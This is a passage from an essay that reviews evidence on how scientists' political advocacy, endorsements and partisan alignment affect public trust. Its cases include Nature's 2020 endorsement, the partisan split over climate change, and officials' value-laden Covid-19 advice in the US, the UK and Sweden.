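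Participants also gave their ratings within minutes of reading. The loss from one arrest might disappear by the following week, or it might grow as people read about more arrests. Van Sebille and colleagues suggest that repeated advocacy by many climate scientists could eventually increase credibility, but they did not follow their readers over time, so they had no evidence on this.

The biggest gap in these experiments is that they recruited members of the public and students, not officials. They therefore measured credibility and sometimes trust in a field, but never scientists' access to officials. Oppenheimer lost his clearance, and Nixon's advisers lost their committee, because of what a few powerful people thought of them. An official who regularly consults a scientist knows her work much better than someone who has read one profile of her, so a single article may change his opinion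 less. But he also has more to lose from her advocacy, since she might use her standing to oppose his programme. These experiments cannot show which of these matters more to him.

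## When trust in scientists divides along party lines

Experts who side with a political party lose trust among its opponents and gain little among its supporters. None of the fictional scientists in the advocacy experiments sided with a party. Politicians and companies can also make a whole field partisan by drawing it into their disputes, whatever its members do.

### How a field becomes partisan

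Most people cannot check a claim about the climate or a vaccine, so they look at who believes it. They have some reason to accept the claim if politicians they trust accept it, and some reason to doubt it if they hear it mainly from politicians they distrust. After one party has cited a field for long enough, people start to treat the field as that party's ally, and those who distrust the party doubt the field's next finding before any politician has mentioned it.

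*Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes how climate change went from a "hard" issue, which seemed to require technical expertise, to an "easy" one on which people have familiar and stable reactions. A voter has little incentive to resist this shift, because her opinion has almost no effect on the climate, while disagreeing with all her friends may hurt her a good deal.

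Some of this is ordinary inference. A Republican who learns that a scientist wants the Democrats to win has reason to discount her advice because her aims differ from his, as the legislator does in Crawford and Sobel's model. But people may also discount a scientist's advice on questions where they share her aims, such as whether a vaccine works.

### Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden

In October 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president and criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. Floyd Jiuyun Zhang of Stanford University tested the endorsement's effects in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. In July and August 2021 he recruited 4,260 American adults. Half read a summary and a screenshot of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. He analysed the answers of the 3,885 who preferred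 Biden or Trump.

Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in Nature's knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Both drops are larger than the 0.54 drop that Thürmer and colleagues found for a scientist arrested at a protest. Biden supporters thought the journal was slightly better informed (by 0.11) and about as impartial as before.

Zhang also offered all participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. The Delta variant was spreading fast at the time. Participants could choose Nature, the Mayo Clinic (an American hospital group), news websites, any combination of these, or nothing. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the new design asked for Nature's article, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Some of those who didn't ask for it may have got the same facts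 from the Mayo Clinic, but they still turned down a source on a subject that affected their own health.

Trump supporters who read about the endorsement also trusted American scientists in general less, rating them 0.13 standard deviations lower on knowledge and 0.16 lower on impartiality. These drops are about a sixth of the existing gap in trust between Trump and Biden supporters, so one endorsement can widen that gap but cannot explain most of it. The endorsement had no clear effect on whether people believed that humans are changing the climate.

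Nature's endorsement did very little to persuade people. Zhang asked which candidate would have handled the pandemic better and which made better use of science, the subjects of the endorsement, and neither group's answers changed noticeably.

Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement by Nature very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in the journal as those who were sure it had made one. They seem to have lowered their opinion of Nature because they learned something new about it. If the message had merely put people in a partisan mood, their expectations should not have mattered.

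The experiment shows how the endorsement could affect people who heard of it, but not how many people heard of it or how long the effect lasted. Nature is also unusually famous, so an endorsement from a less well-known journal might do less harm to trust in scientists in general. An endorsement might also help a candidate by increasing donations or turnout without changing anyone's mind, but Zhang did not measure either. *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise* concludes that scientists need not stay out of polarised issues, but that endorsing a candidate may go too far.

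### What scientists post

Individual scientists also take political positions on social media. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized Scientists*, studied about 98,000 American academics on Twitter from 2016 to 2022. They used language models to find posts on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution and racial equality, and to classify each one as for, against or neutral. Only about 5% of the academics' posts were about these topics, but 44% of the academics took a side at least once, compared with 7% of ordinary American users. The share was highest among social scientists (65%) and lowest among medical researchers (38%).

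The researchers then ran experiments with about 4,000 Americans. In the main experiment, 1,704 people each rated five invented scientists, who differed in sex, field, seniority and university. Each profile also had a Twitter biography and a real post that placed the scientist somewhere between strongly Democratic and strongly Republican.

| Scientist's politics | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
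|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

*Credibility compared with a politically neutral scientist, from Alabrese and colleagues. Democrats and Republicans include people who lean towards each party.*

On average, people found the neutral scientist most credible, and more strongly partisan posts reduced credibility more. But these averages are misleading because the loss depends on the reader's party. A strongly Democratic scientist loses 11% of her credibility overall, but about a quarter among Republicans and almost none among Democrats, so her Democratic friends and colleagues may never notice the loss.

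Strongly Republican scientists did much worse, and even Republicans rated them lower. The choice of posts may explain part of the difference, because nobody can match Republican and Democratic posts exactly on how extreme they are.

A scientist's field made no difference, even when it matched the subject of her post. In another experiment, the researchers showed people one economist, who had shared research on either a politically charged subject or a neutral one. Republicans found the economist less credible after seeing research that conflicted with their views, even when nothing indicated the economist's party. A scientist can therefore lose credibility just by reporting results on a partisan subject.

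Alabrese and colleagues also tested 135 journalists, who help decide which scientists the public hears from. The journalists rated a strongly Republican scientist 33% less credible than a neutral one. They rated a strongly Democratic scientist 5% less credible, a difference that could be due to chance. But 62% of the journalists were liberals, and the conservatives rated the Democratic scientist 18% to 28% lower than the neutral one, depending on the question.

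In a separate survey, 128 scientists expected a larger penalty than the experiments found, and many said they hesitated to post about politics. Like the climate scientists who spoke to Messling and colleagues, they may be somewhat more afraid than necessary, at least of moderate posts.

### The March for Science

On 22 April 2017, three months after Trump took office, people rallied for science in cities across the United States. The organisers said they were defending facts and not opposing the president. WUTC (2017), a Tennessee radio station, reported that advocates of the march were generally careful to separate science from party politics.

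Motta (2018), in *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists*, surveyed the same people three days before the march and two days after it. Liberals' opinions of scientists had improved and conservatives' had worsened. Conservatives, for instance, had become more likely to agree that scientists care more about personal gain than about solving important problems. In Scientific American's *New Activism by Scientists Can Lead to Partisan Backlash* (2020), Motta wrote that the survey covered 350 people and that the gap between liberals and conservatives grew by 11%. Opinions of scientific research hardly changed.

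Motta studied a real event with real news coverage, which the experiments lack. But the sample was small, and the whole country was exposed to the march at once, so there was no comparison group and other news that week could have changed opinion. The result is plausible mainly because it matches Zhang's, and it suggests that people can see a march as partisan even when it doesn't name a party.

*Americans divided on whether recent science protests will benefit scientists' causes* (2017) describes a Pew survey in which 61% of Democrats but only 22% of Republicans thought the protests would raise public support for science. Just 7% of all adults thought the protests would do harm.

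*Science shouldn't be political* (2026), an article in the Journal of Academic Ethics, concludes that scientists should generally stay out of politics, except in rare cases where science gains more from their involvement than it loses in public trust. Motta applies much the same test but is more hopeful about the result. He notes that the march left behind an organisation that still writes to elected officials, and that scientists who win seats in Congress can defend research budgets. The two positions differ on how often the gains are large enough, and a survey of attitudes cannot settle that question because it measures lost trust but not effects on research budgets.

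### How climate change became a partisan issue

Republican leaders in the 1980s and early 1990s were willing to sign environmental treaties. President Reagan called the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, "a monumental achievement", and the Senate approved it unanimously in 1988. His administration also helped create the IPCC. That summer, during a severe drought, James Hansen told Congress he was 99% certain that the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. Some of his colleagues said publicly that he had gone beyond the evidence, but climate change was not yet a partisan issue. In 1992, under the first President Bush, the Senate approved the United Nations' framework treaty on climate change without a recorded vote.

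The parties moved apart over the next five years. Al Gore, who had studied under the climate scientist Roger Revelle and led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research, became vice-president in 1993. The new administration proposed an energy tax, but the plan was so unpopular that the administration settled for a small increase in the petrol tax. The Republicans campaigned against the energy tax, among much else, and in 1994 won the House of Representatives for the first time in forty years. They held fewer hearings on climate change and invited about as many sceptics as mainstream scientists.

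In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not poor ones. That December Vice President Gore flew to Kyoto and helped secure a treaty of this kind, which President Clinton never sent to the Senate. Researchers who polled Americans before and after the debate over Kyoto found that average opinion nationally had barely changed, but strong Democrats had moved towards Clinton's policy and strong Republicans away from it.

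In *From Anti-Government to Anti-Science* (2022), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway report that by 2020, 88% of Democrats but only 31% of Republicans considered climate change a major threat to the country. The share of Republicans who accepted that the planet was warming had fallen from about 75% in 2000 to about 55%, even as the evidence for it grew much stronger.

### Alliances, party leaders and organised doubt

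Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the long-term effects of AI, puts part of the blame on environmentalists' choice of allies. In the group's *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, written partly for AI safety campaigners, he argues that they worked with rising Democrats such as Gore and neglected Republicans who were still willing to listen. By his account, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism as late as 1995. He accepts that fossil fuel companies deserve more of the blame, but focuses on environmentalists because a movement can control only its own choices.

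A critic on the forum LessWrong replied, in *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"*, that Heninger offers very little evidence that these Republicans were available and seems to assume environmentalists could have produced a Republican Al Gore. The critic suggests instead that a split was inevitable once climate policy threatened the profits of an industry powerful enough to win a party's support. The ozone treaty fits this explanation, because the makers of the banned chemicals could hope to sell substitutes, while oil companies had no similarly easy alternative. But Britain also had large oil companies, and its Conservative Party kept supporting climate policy long after the Republicans had stopped.

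Scientists seem to have played only a small part in these alliances. Heninger's account is mostly about campaigners and politicians, and the timing doesn't fit a backlash against scientists very well. Hansen's testimony was a highly conspicuous warning from a scientist, yet according to Motta, both conservatives and liberals had high trust in scientists until the mid-1990s.

The evidence that voters reacted to party leaders is better. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with a computer analysis of news coverage. It found that climate scepticism, including among Republicans, tracked what party leaders were saying, and that messages from Democrats mattered most. On this account, many Republicans became sceptical because prominent Democrats kept telling them to care. However, the quarterly data begin in 2001, after the split had started, and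 the longer series has only one figure a year. Democratic leaders may also have spoken up more because Republicans were resisting. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment with 3,000 people, which they present as further evidence that party leaders' messages cause the scepticism.

Oreskes and Conway blame the partisan divide in trust on a deliberate campaign. Their book *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) traced how a small group of scientists helped cast doubt on research into tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. It mainly argues that these scientists were defending free markets. In a 2022 essay, Oreskes and Conway wrote that the scientists "doubted the science because they opposed these laws and treaties". The essay also describes how, in the 1920s, the electricity industry paid academics to rewrite textbooks in favour of private power, and how, in the 1930s, the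 National Association of Manufacturers spent more than half its income on publicity against the New Deal. Oreskes and Conway argue that business leaders taught conservatives to distrust government, and that scientists whose findings called for regulation became "collateral damage".

In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations before it disbanded in 2001. Conservative think tanks published sceptical reports about climate change, a few a year at first and many more from about 1996.

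People disagree about whether the campaign changed voters' minds, though nobody seriously disputes that it happened. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula say there is relatively little evidence that it directly reached or influenced the public. George Marshall, the founder of the charity Climate Outreach, replies that oil companies and think tanks supplied the arguments that filled a gap in the story, and that a confident performer will usually beat a nervous scientist who can't speak without caveats.

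These accounts are more compatible than the debate suggests. A think tank can reach voters indirectly, through congressmen and journalists. Industry gave Republican politicians a reason and arguments for opposing climate policy, and the prominence of Gore and other Democrats led Republican voters to see it as a Democratic cause. On this evidence, climate scientists' opponents and political allies did far more to divide the public than the scientists did. Most of the division is therefore not a legitimacy cost in the strict sense, because it did not result from the scientists' own bid for influence.

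A partisan divide in trust does not by itself show that allying with one party is a mistake. Heninger's critic argues that without Gore, perhaps neither party would have pursued serious climate policy, and notes that he nearly won the presidency in 2000. Later events support both sides. In 2022 Congress passed the largest climate law in American history without any Republican votes, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of its tax credits.

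### Whether the gap can be narrowed

The partisan gap in trust would be fairly limited if conservatives distrusted only scientists whose work leads to regulation. *Clarifying anti-reflexivity*, a commentary on research by McCright and colleagues, describes such a pattern in 2013, when conservatives had less trust than liberals in scientists who study harm to health and the environment, but somewhat more in scientists who develop new products.

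A larger study has since found a broader gap. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens, 2025) surveyed 7,800 Americans about scientists in 35 fields and found that liberals trusted most kinds of scientist more than conservatives did, though by varying amounts. CIDRAP's *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests* notes that the gap extended to fields that contribute to economic growth. The two studies used different questions, so they do not prove that distrust has spread, though Oreskes and Conway's idea of a spillover implies that it would.

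Gligorić and colleagues also tested five short messages meant to raise conservatives' trust, each based on a theory of why people distrust scientists, and none worked. The study was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the plan before there were any results, so the failures are as informative as successes would have been. In the University of Amsterdam's *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science* (2025), Rutjens said that narrowing the gap is not impossible but would take stronger measures that show people what science can contribute to their own lives.

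Other researchers have had small successes. *Preregistration*, the plan for a test of twenty messages about climate scientists, cites one study in which an infographic about how science works slightly increased trust, and another in which people rated scientists as more expert when the scientists presented both sides of an argument. These effects are tiny compared with the trust Nature lost among Trump supporters from one short message. Losing trust across party lines appears to be much easier than winning it back.

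However, the gap is not a fixed feature of conservatism. Dolan (2025) notes in *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* that trust is generally high even among conservatives. The gap also depends on the subject. Good Authority, a political science website, reports that in 2016 scientific research was among the least partisan of more than twenty kinds of public spending, while the environment was among the three most partisan.

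### Trust that follows the presidency

Trust in an institution can also shift quickly from one party's supporters to the other's when control of the institution changes. In July and August 2026, AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, worked with USAFacts, a non-profit that publishes government data, to survey 1,036 American adults on how much they trusted information from federal agencies. It compared the answers with those from 2024, when Biden was president.

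| At least moderate trust in federal agencies' information | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 72% | 41% |
| Republicans | 26% | 49% |

Democrats' trust in the agencies went from 46 points above Republicans' to 8 points below. The 8-point gap could be sampling error, since the sample includes only a few hundred people from each party, but the changes of 23 and 31 points within the parties are too large for that. Some Democrats may have had good reasons to lose trust, such as what the new administration had done to the agencies. But that would not explain why Republicans came to trust the same agencies more, unless each party was reacting to who ran them.

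Trust in scientists themselves has not switched between parties in this way. In the Pew series, Democrats were still far more confident in them than Republicans nine months into Trump's second term, and Oreskes and Conway found no obvious link between opinions on climate change and the party in the White House. A university epidemiologist's audience is therefore divided but fairly stable. If she joins a federal agency and speaks on its behalf, an election may reverse which party's supporters believe her, even though her findings haven't changed.

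## Value judgements presented as science in pandemic advice

Health officials in 2020 had to give advice before the evidence was good, and waiting could also lead to deaths. How much evidence they needed depended partly on which mistake they judged to be worse. Some officials presented these value judgements as scientific findings. Critics have blamed experts' conduct for the fall in trust in scientists and for the upheaval in American health agencies. Most of the faults they describe were real, but there is little evidence that they caused either result.

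### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Carl Hempel, who introduced the term, argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a rule for accepting one must take into account how bad each possible mistake would be. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to choices scientists make before they reach a conclusion, such as the standard of statistical significance. In any given experiment, a stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers.

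Her main example is dioxin, a pollutant that causes cancer in rats. In one study, rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than untreated rats. That dose may have been safe, or the groups of 50 rats may have been too small to reveal one extra cancer per hundred animals. At that rate, a million people would have 10,000 extra cancers. Countries that assumed a safe threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not. If no safe threshold exists, the looser limits will make people ill, but if one does, industry will pay for needless controls under the stricter limits.

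Other philosophers, including Ernan McMullin, replied that whoever uses the science should weigh such consequences, so a scientist should report the evidence and let a minister decide. Douglas answers that people act on what scientists affirm, and that scientists make many of the judgements so early in the research that no minister ever sees them. She adds that values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but that wanting something to be true is never evidence for it.

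Mask advice is an example of this in public health. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 30% chance that masks worn by the public would slow an epidemic. If they work, recommending them will save 1,000 lives. But the public would buy masks that hospitals need, which would cause 600 deaths whether or not masks slow the epidemic. On average the recommendation would save 300 lives and cause 600 deaths, so the agency should advise against masks unless it thinks the chance that they work is above 60%. Now suppose people can make their own masks from cloth, which cuts the deaths from hospital shortages to 50. The chance that masks work now only has to be above 5%, so the agency should recommend them, even though the evidence on whether they work hasn't changed.

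Suppose an agency thinks there is a 30% chance that masks help, but tells the public only that they do not work. Its listeners cannot tell that the advice depends on hospital supplies. This is stealth advocacy in Pielke's sense. When supplies improve and the advice changes, the agency will seem to have been wrong or to have lied about the science. It could have told people that masks might help but that nurses needed them more.

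### The advice against masks

American officials did something close to this in early 2020, although they were more open about the shortage than their critics often acknowledge. In February, Surgeon General Jerome Adams told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. *Surgeon general defends reversal on face mask policy* (Axios, 2020) quotes him as writing that masks were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching" the virus, and that a shortage would endanger health workers and their communities.

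On 8 March Anthony Fauci, the director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, told *60 Minutes* that there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask". Opponents later circulated a clip of this remark without its date. *Outdated Fauci Video on Face Masks Shared Out of Context* (2020), by FactCheck.org, gives more of the interview. Fauci also said that a mask "might even block a droplet", that wearers tend to touch their faces, and that he was not against people wearing one. When the interviewer asked whether wearing masks could lead to a shortage, he answered, "Exactly, that's the point."

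On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began recommending cloth face coverings in public, citing recent studies showing that people without symptoms could spread the virus. A Stanford physician told FactCheck.org that officials had not known this in early March. But HuffPost reports that the CDC had already confirmed such spread when Adams wrote his tweet. Fauci had said at the end of January that a German case report left no doubt about it, though the patient in that report turned out to have had mild symptoms. Officials already knew that symptomless spread could happen, but they probably learned in March how common it was. This partly justifies the change in advice, because the more people spread a virus unknowingly, the stronger the case for everyone to wear a mask.

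Adams defended the change by saying, "When we learn better, we do better." In June 2020, according to The Hill, Fauci said that health experts had been worried about the supply of protective equipment. In a later television interview, he instead stressed how little evidence there had been that masks worked. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an article in reply, arguing that bad economics, not uncertain science, had caused his mistake.

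Between February and April the evidence changed, and so did the supply problem, because cloth coverings did not reduce hospitals' supplies. Outsiders therefore could not tell which change had led officials to change their advice. Officials had a reasonable argument about who needed masks most, and they were wrong to add an unqualified claim about effectiveness that the argument did not need.

### The herd immunity threshold

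A population reaches herd immunity when enough people are immune that an outbreak shrinks. If each infected person would infect *R* others in a population without immunity, the share who must be immune is 1 − 1/*R*. Early estimates of *R* were about 3, which gives 67%. If *R* is 5, the share is 80%.

Fauci at first cited the usual range of 60% to 70% for the herd immunity threshold. In late 2020 he began saying 70% to 75%, and by mid-December he was going as high as 85%. He told the New York Times, in an article the Deccan Herald reprinted, that he had raised the figure deliberately, partly because of new science and partly because he felt the country was ready to hear what he really thought. He said he had given the 70% to 75% range when polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. When newer polls showed 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit". He believed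 the true figure lay between 70% and 90%, but he would not say 90% because it might discourage people.

The higher figures were scientifically reasonable. Researchers had undercounted early infections in China, and the virus was becoming more transmissible. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, agreed that the threshold could be 85% or more, though he called that a "guesstimate". A post on a PLOS blog defended Fauci by arguing that a more infectious variant raises *R* and therefore the threshold. Three days after the article appeared, Fauci told CNN (2020) that he had extrapolated from measles and that nobody knew the real number. He conceded that there was "a bit of that" when asked whether he had also based his estimate on what people would accept.

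New variants do not excuse what Fauci conceded. The economist David Friedman pointed out in *Fauci, Lying, Greyhound Racing, and Trump* that polls about vaccines are not evidence about the threshold. The mask advice arguably weighed the consequences of two errors, which Douglas allows, but here Fauci let the effect he wanted on his audience change the number he gave them. Fauci could have stated his whole range and still urged everyone to get vaccinated.

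The direct harm was probably small, because the advice to get vaccinated was the same whether the herd immunity threshold was 70% or 90%. Lasting herd immunity never arrived anyway, as immunity faded and new variants infected vaccinated people. But readers of the interview learned that Fauci's public estimates could differ from his private ones, and they could not tell which other estimates he had adjusted.

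### The open letter on protests

In late May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and large protests against racism followed while many states still restricted gatherings. In early June more than 1,200 health professionals and supporters signed an open letter that infectious disease specialists at the University of Washington had started. The signatories wrote that "we do not condemn these gatherings as risky for COVID-19 transmission" and supported the protests as vital to public health, particularly the health of black Americans. They added that this was not a permissive stance on all gatherings, particularly protests against stay-at-home orders.

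Critics accused the signatories of applying unequal standards. For months, officials had told people that they could not hold a normal funeral or visit a dying parent, however much it mattered to them. Now health professionals were saying that one cause mattered enough to justify the risk. The signatories were open about their values, so they could not fairly be accused of withholding their reasons.

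The letter has a reasonable defence. It urged protesters to wear masks and keep their distance, and asked the police not to use tear gas, which makes people cough. The marches were outdoors, where the virus spreads less easily, and would have gone ahead whatever epidemiologists said. Racism also shortens lives, so its effects on health are a proper subject for the profession. A later study of more than 300 American cities, by Dhaval Dave and colleagues, found no sign that the protests had caused a rise in cases, partly because other residents stayed at home more.

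But the signatories could not have known that in advance. They had the expertise to judge roughly how the virus spreads in a crowd and how far black Americans' health lagged behind that of white Americans, but not how much a march would narrow that gap, and the comparison depended on this. A worshipper could have made the same kind of argument for a church service with as much evidence. The letter would have been fairer if it had given the same advice on reducing risk to everyone who felt bound to gather, including people protesting against lockdowns.

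Some evidence suggests that prominent experts leaned liberal more generally. *#EpiTwitter* (Rao, Sabri and colleagues, 2024) analysed posts by 489 influential public health experts from January 2020 to January 2021. The experts expressed more positive emotion in posts directed at liberals and more negative emotion towards leading conservatives, including politicians. The researchers chose accounts that other experts often shared, so the sample may not represent the profession. Republicans also held the White House that year, so criticism of the federal response was bound to fall mainly on them.

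### The Great Barrington Declaration

On 4 October 2020, professors Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard published the Great Barrington Declaration, a statement against lockdowns. They argued that lockdowns were doing serious harm, for example through missed cancer screening and lost schooling. They proposed "focused protection", under which people at low risk would live normally and build up immunity through infection while society shielded the old and the sick.

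Four days later Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), emailed Fauci about the "three fringe epidemiologists". He wanted a "quick and devastating published take down" of their premises. He also told the Washington Post that their view was fringe and dangerous. In mid-October scientists replied in the Lancet with the John Snow Memorandum, which called the idea a dangerous fallacy unsupported by the evidence.

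Much of this was ordinary scientific argument, and the critics had a strong case. The Declaration said little about how to shield old people who lived with their grandchildren or depended on carers who went home every night. Delaying infection also became much more valuable in November, when the first successful vaccine trial reported its results, because many people who avoided the virus that autumn could have some protection when they were later exposed.

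Collins's email differed from a colleague's criticism because he ran the world's largest public funder of medical research, and scientists who hoped for grants had reason to notice what he called fringe. The label also hid how much of the dispute was about values. Collins acknowledged something like this in 2023, when he said that public health officials had attached "infinite value" to stopping the disease and saving a life, and none to whether this disrupted people's lives, the economy or children's schooling.

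The charge of closing off dissent is only partly right. YouTube removed a video of a discussion between Florida's governor and several scientists, including the Declaration's authors, and Twitter temporarily limited the reach of Bhattacharya's account. He and Kulldorff joined a lawsuit claiming that federal officials had pressed the platforms to censor them. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether officials had broken the law. But the three authors had met the American health secretary the day after they published, before Collins wrote his email. Their opponents tried to damage their reputation among scientists and the public, but did not keep them away from politicians.

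### Evidence that these episodes changed trust

Many people are sure that episodes such as the mixed message on masks damaged trust in public health. In July 2020 Fauci said that this message had been "detrimental" in getting the later advice across, according to Michigan Public (2020). He was in a good position to notice, but this was his opinion, and most later claims that a particular episode destroyed trust are also opinions.

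*COVID-19 and Masking Disparities*, a study of comments on the CDC's Facebook page, comes closer to evidence. In 74 posts, 7% of the total, commenters were furious at the CDC for contradicting itself. One wrote that "red flags went up" when the government said masks were unnecessary. So some people did react this way. But people who comment on an agency's page are not typical, and nobody had measured their trust beforehand.

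Polls by KFF, a health policy organisation, show that the share of Republicans who trusted Fauci fell from about three-quarters in April 2020 to about half in September, while Democrats' trust stayed high. Both parties had heard the same advice on masks. The partisan difference fits the White House's public criticism of Fauci that summer better than it fits a general reaction to his mistakes, although Republicans may also have heard more about those mistakes. Trump also affected public understanding himself. *A Failure to Communicate?* recounts that he admitted in a March interview to playing down the virus, saying he wanted to avoid panic, and that the admission became public only in September.

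Dates help test some of the other claims. In the Pew series, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in scientists was 39% in April 2020 and still 39% in November, after the mask reversal, the protest letter and the Declaration. A rise among Democrats could have hidden an early loss among Republicans, and some damage may have taken time to appear. The share fell to 29% by December 2021. The emails about the Declaration cannot explain that fall, because they became public only in the middle of that month. Fauci's herd immunity interview came at about the right time to have contributed, but so did a new president, the vaccination campaign and arguments over vaccine mandates, all of which affected many more people.

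The best evidence about withholding reasons comes from experiments that Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues published in 2021. They varied how openly a message described a new vaccine to more than 13,000 people in Denmark and the United States. Being frank about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated. Fauci's fear of discouraging people therefore had some basis, but his remedy risked lowering trust. The experiments don't measure how much of the actual decline in trust was caused by evasive advice.

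### "Following the science" and the UK inquiry

In Britain, it was often ministers who presented value judgements as science. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* report, published in November 2025, found that some version of the phrase "following the science" came up at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. The report concluded that the phrase blurred the boundary between advice and policy, obscured ministers' responsibility for their decisions, and might have contributed to the abuse that scientists suffered. Boris Johnson told the inquiry that he had seen the limits of the phrase by 28 February 2020, but his government kept using it.

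The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that SAGE, the government's emergency scientific committee, provided high-quality advice at great speed, but that ministers limited its usefulness by not stating clear objectives. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, testified that his group was slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March because it was not clear that such radical measures were politically acceptable. The modellers' guess about what ministers would tolerate was the kind of early, unseen judgement that Douglas describes, and it left ministers with less analysis of a policy they adopted within weeks.

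Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, thought that SAGE's practice of recording only an agreed view gave ministers too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, then England's deputy chief medical officer, answered that a prime minister faced with several opinions would ask which one to listen to and end up relying on one person. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry mostly agreed with Van-Tam, but it wanted future minutes to state how confident the scientists were and explain what was uncertain. It also wanted advisers to offer a menu of options, a role close to that of Pielke's honest broker.

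The secrecy around SAGE also caused problems. In spring 2020 David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group called Independent SAGE, which gave its advice in public. One of its members, Susan Michie, told the inquiry that this secrecy was the main reason for creating it. The inquiry recommended that governments publish technical advice, including economic advice, as early as possible. Publishing only the science in 2020 had made it look as though nothing else had influenced decisions. The UK government has said it broadly agrees with the recommendations.

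*Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (Heneghan and Jefferson, 2025) complains that the inquiry took too many premises at face value and did not ask why advisers had failed to challenge assumptions that proved wrong. Carl Heneghan, an Oxford professor, opposed the government's approach but was still heard. On 20 September 2020 he joined a meeting at which Johnson listened to dissenting scientists and to Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, and he kept talking to Johnson and his staff until 1 November.

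### Sweden's independent agency

Tegnell had a much more powerful role than his British counterparts. Swedish ministers may not tell a government agency how to decide an individual case, and by custom they rely heavily on agencies' expertise. The Public Health Agency, where Tegnell worked, therefore shaped most of the country's response and explained it at its own press conferences. The agency relied mainly on voluntary measures and kept schools open for younger children. Swedes who disliked the policy could see who was largely responsible for it.

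This arrangement still involved value judgements, but it left more of them to unelected officials. In March 2020 Tegnell wrote to his Finnish counterpart that keeping schools open might help the population reach herd immunity faster. In public he denied that herd immunity was the aim. When journalists obtained the emails that summer, he said he had been discussing a possible effect of the policy. That may be true, but parents deciding whether to send a child to school would have wanted to know that he had considered that effect.

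An official commission reported in February 2022 that Sweden had been fundamentally right to rely mainly on voluntary measures, but should have acted earlier and more forcefully in the first weeks. It also criticised the government for depending too one-sidedly on the agency's assessments. Both supporters and opponents of lockdowns cite Sweden's results. Sweden had far more deaths in 2020 than Norway, Denmark or Finland, but most estimates put its excess deaths from 2020 to 2022 among the lowest in Europe.

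Public confidence in the agency was high in the spring of 2020 and fell during the deadly second wave that winter. The agency's independence from ministers made its responsibility clear but gave it no lasting protection from public disappointment. That clarity also depended on politicians staying in the background, which Johnson and Trump were unwilling to do.

### American health agencies after 2024

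In November 2024 President-elect Trump chose Bhattacharya to run the NIH, the agency whose director had called him fringe. The Senate confirmed him in March 2025 by 53 to 47. At his hearing Bhattacharya accused the agency's former leaders of not tolerating ideas that differed from their own, and promised to encourage dissent. In February 2026 he also became acting director of the CDC.

Other changes went much further than a new attitude to dissent. The new health secretary was Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a lawyer who had campaigned against vaccines for years. In June 2025 he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, and the new members he appointed included Kulldorff. In August the White House dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office. She testified that Kennedy had demanded she approve vaccine recommendations in advance,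 which he denied. In January 2026 the CDC reduced the number of diseases covered by its vaccine recommendations for all children from 17 to 11, and medical organisations challenged the change in court.

The NIH also cancelled many research grants, including work on racial inequality and gender identity. In June 2025 hundreds of its employees protested in the Bethesda Declaration, named after the NIH's home town and Bhattacharya's own declaration. Bhattacharya replied that their statement contained misconceptions but that respectful dissent was productive.

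Experts' conduct probably contributed to Bhattacharya's appointment. He was a health economist who had never run a large agency, and he owed much of his public standing to the Declaration and to how its opponents had treated him. Collins's email let him argue that the NIH needed a leader who had suffered from its intolerance. If Collins had answered the Declaration only with evidence, Trump might still have wanted a critic of lockdowns, but Bhattacharya would have had a weaker case for the job.

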